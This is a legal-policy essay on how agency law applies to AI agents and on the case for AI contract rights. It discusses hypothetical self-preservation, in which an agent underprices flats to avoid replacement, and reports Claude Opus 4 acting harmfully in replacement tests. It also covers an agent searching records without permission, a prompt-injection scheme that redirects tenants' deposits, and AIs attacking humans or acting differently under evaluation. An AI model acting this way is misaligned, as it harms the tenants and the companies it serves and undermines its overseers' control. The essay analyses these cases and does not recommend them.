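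An AI agent's intentions are harder to establish, and Kolt describes defining the intent of algorithms as one way of adapting the law to AI. A judge could instead ask whether the conduct advanced the task the company set. Inventing an applicant to raise the rent advances that task, while using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency does not. A court that regards software as the company's tool might still hold the company responsible for the mining.

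None of these rules measures the pressure on the tenant. When the agent disobeys the company, the tenant still has no more flats to choose from, and the company can still wait just as long for a new tenant. The agent may even use an advantage that nobody meant to give it. For example, it might search the property group's records without permission and learn how tenants of other letting companies reacted to late offers. The group could fairly say that it never shared those records, and this might protect it from liability. But the tenant still faced a better-informed landlord, and a judge should consider that when deciding how much choice the tenant had.

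The agent's disobedience can also help the tenant. If the agent drops the exit fee against its instructions, the tenant has not faced the company's full bargaining power on that term, however strict the instructions were.

### When the agent works against the company

The law normally treats a company as knowing what its agent knows. DeMott (2003) concedes that it is counter-intuitive to assume one person knows something merely because another does, but considers this assumption central to agency law. It is least convincing when the agent is cheating the company, because the agent is unlikely to tell the company about it.

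Under the adverse-interest exception, courts do not treat a principal as knowing what an agent learned while acting entirely against the principal's interests (Loewenstein 2013, *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*). The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception* extends this to acts, which do not count as the principal's if the agent acted solely for its own purposes or a third party's.

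The exception is narrow, because the agent generally has to "completely abandon the principal's interests". Even then, jurors may hold the principal liable if the agent acted within its authority and one of these conditions is met:

- The outsider dealt with the agent in good faith and had no reason to know that it was acting against the principal.
- The principal ratified the conduct or knowingly received a benefit from it.
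- The agent was the principal's sole representative or the officer in charge.

Suppose a fraudster hides instructions in a document that a letting company's AI agent reads, and the agent starts asking tenants to pay their deposits into the fraudster's account. Although the agent is now working solely for the fraudster, a tenant who paid in good faith could still have a claim against the company if the agent normally collects deposits. The claim would be weaker if the agent had asked for payment in gift cards, because that request should have made the tenant suspicious.

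An AI agent might also behave as if it had an aim of its own. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. The model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but behaved harmfully when it had no other options.

Suppose the letting company plans to replace its agent if more than five flats stand empty, and the agent avoids being replaced by letting flats at 900 a month. The company's minimum is 1,000, so it loses 100 a month on each of these flats. But the agent hasn't completely abandoned the company's interests, since the company wants its flats let and collects the rent. A tenant who accepted 900 would have had little reason to suspect disloyalty, so the company would probably have to honour the lease.

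The sole-representative condition would fit an A-corp, the proposed company run by AIs, better than the letting company, which has 40 staff. The tenant could still argue that nobody else at the letting company dealt with renewals.

A company that relied on the adverse-interest exception would also have to explain how a tool can be disloyal. The company would be inconsistent if it treated the AI as equipment when it worked well and as a disloyal employee when it didn't.

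The agent's disloyalty matters to bargaining power only if it changed what the tenant faced. When the agent let a flat at 900 to avoid replacement, the company's ability to wait did not work against the tenant. But if the agent had insisted on exit fees because it expected the extra income to save it from replacement, the tenant would have faced the same fee as with a loyal agent, and the landlord would have kept the money. In that case, a judge should count the agent's skill as the company's, whatever the agent's aim.

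### When the AI bargains with its developer

An AI that negotiates with its own developer has no company's resources to draw on. Suppose that together they could produce 100 units of something both can use, such as computing time. Without a deal, the developer could produce 80 with a replacement model, and the AI would produce nothing. Cooperation therefore creates a surplus of 20, and splitting that surplus equally gives the AI 10 and the developer 90.

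Greater capability doesn't necessarily strengthen the AI's bargaining position. If the AI's work were worth 200 but the developer could replace it with a model worth 190, the AI would get only 5, half the difference.

Even these figures overstate the AI's position, because they hold only if the AI can refuse a deal. The developer can switch the AI off, copy it or retrain it. Retraining can change what the AI wants, which is a power ordinary negotiators don't have over each other. If 10 seems too much, the developer can try to train the AI to be content with 1.

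The AI can't turn to the courts either. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt expects AI agents to become "consumers of law", using contracts and courts to pursue their goals. A company's agent can rely on the company's legal personality to do this, but an AI in a dispute with that company cannot. Kolt mentions asking humans for help as a possible workaround, through platforms that already let AI agents hire people. The AI would need money to pay them, and hiring someone would not create a right for that person to enforce.

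Kolt also notes that several Claude models helped write the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, often by providing first drafts. This gave the models some influence over their own rules, but they contributed at Anthropic's invitation and had no legal power to reject the final text.

### The case for contract rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), who both also worked on the A-corp proposal, argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs. Their main concern is human safety, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. It applies to future AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan strategically and are powerful enough to have some chance of escaping human control.

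Under current law, such an AI would be its developer's property, and the developer could alter or destroy it at will. Salib and Goldstein think the developer would have good reason to, because an AI whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI would expect to be altered or destroyed, and so would have reason to strike first.

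They model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, an attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is therefore better for each side whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

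Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect humans to destroy them. A right not to be deleted might work, but only if humans could leave obedient AIs with more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting and still keep more than 3,000 themselves. Attacking an unresisting side yields 5,000, so humans could give the AIs 1,500 and keep 3,500. If it yielded only 3,999, no division would meet both conditions. The AIs might also doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

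Salib and Goldstein think trade is more promising because both sides gain from it. In their example of an ordinary sale without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so they don't trade and each ends up with 1. If the seller can sue, the buyer gets only 2 by cheating, while an honest sale gives each side 3. Similarly, humans might offer an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Over many such deals, the expected gains from trade could exceed what either side would get by attacking.

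They don't suggest a contract in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other, because after a serious breach nobody would be left to sue. Trade wouldn't guarantee peace either, because even in their model with contract rights, a side that expects an attack does better to attack. The law would help by giving each side a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

Contract rights would also strengthen the AI's position against its developer. In the first example, the AI got 10 and the developer 90. If the AI could earn 15 by working for somebody else, the surplus would fall to 5. Splitting that surplus equally would give the AI 17.5 and the developer 82.5. The AI would gain this only if the developer could not respond by deleting or retraining it.

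A company that pays to train an AI may not want it to leave for a better offer, so developers may resist giving AIs rights. AXRP's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses whether companies could profitably make AIs with rights.

### Could rights backfire?

Kolt objects that giving AIs legal rights could backfire on humans. Legal recognition helped corporations become powerful enough to shape the law, sometimes for antisocial ends, and AIs with broad rights might do the same.

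Salib and Goldstein reply that even a wealthy AI would have reason to avoid conflict. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% on average, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to reproduce or to have full privacy. Courts could stop recognising the contracts and property of an AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous.

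They accept that this would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could win with trivial losses and had no use for human work. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before human work became useless to it, because even an AI that did every task better than people could gain by leaving the less valuable tasks to them.

This reply works better against the fear of a sudden attack than against Kolt's objection. An AI that slowly gains influence over legislation through lawful spending never has to start a war, so the losses a war would bring don't deter it. Making its rights conditional on good behaviour might help, but only while lawmakers and courts remain independent enough to enforce the conditions.

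### What one developer has promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as it exists, it will keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and the company needs them to run the model again. Anthropic also said that when it retires models, it would interview them about their development and use and record any preferences they have about future models.

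Anthropic does not promise to act on the preferences its models express in retirement interviews. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial support page. Claude Opus 3, which the company retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

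Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories, but that much remained to be done. The promise to keep a model's weights improves the model's alternative to a deal from deletion to storage. That may be a small improvement for an AI that wants to achieve something, because a stored model does nothing. No model could sue if Anthropic broke the promise, but Anthropic says keeping the weights is cheap, so it has less reason to break this promise than a more generous one.

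### Who should prove that the interests are separate?

A judge can look for a commission, a bribe or a competing business to find out whether a human agent had interests of their own. An AI agent usually has none of these, so the evidence has to come mainly from its behaviour. A single broken instruction is weak evidence that the AI's aims differ from the company's, because the AI may have made a mistake.

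Suppose an expert repeats the tenant's negotiation 1,000 times with the same model and instructions, and the agent lets the flat below the minimum rent in 20 of them for no apparent reason. This suggests that the agent is unreliable. If the number rises to 400 when the instructions mention replacing the agent, the agent is behaving as if it wanted to avoid replacement.

Such tests have limits. Kolt notes that AI agents often know when someone is evaluating them and then behave differently. The developer may also have updated the model since the lease was signed. An AI's own account of its interests is weaker evidence, because the developer trained it and the deployer can tell it what to say. Claude Sonnet 3.6's neutral attitude to retirement might mean that it had no interest in continuing, or that it was trained to sound neutral.

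In a dispute with a tenant, the company should have to prove that its agent had separate aims, because it gains by disowning the agent and has the agent's instructions and conversations. A judge could presume that the agent worked for the company, much as courts presume in EU competition law that a parent company influences a wholly owned subsidiary. To rebut this, the company would have to show that the agent pursued a different aim and that this changed what the tenant faced. It should also have to give up whatever it gained from the agent's conduct.

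Written instructions should not be enough to clear a company of responsibility for its agent's lies. The company could tell the agent never to lie, choose whichever version of the agent brings in the highest rents, and blame the software when a lie is discovered. A judge should therefore look at which results the company measured and whether it checked how the agent achieved them.

The burden of proof should be different if somebody claims that an AI is the weaker party against its own developer. They should first have to produce some evidence that the AI consistently pursues an aim of its own, because most software has no interests for a court to protect. The developer should then have to respond to that evidence, since it holds the training records and could have trained the AI to deny having interests.
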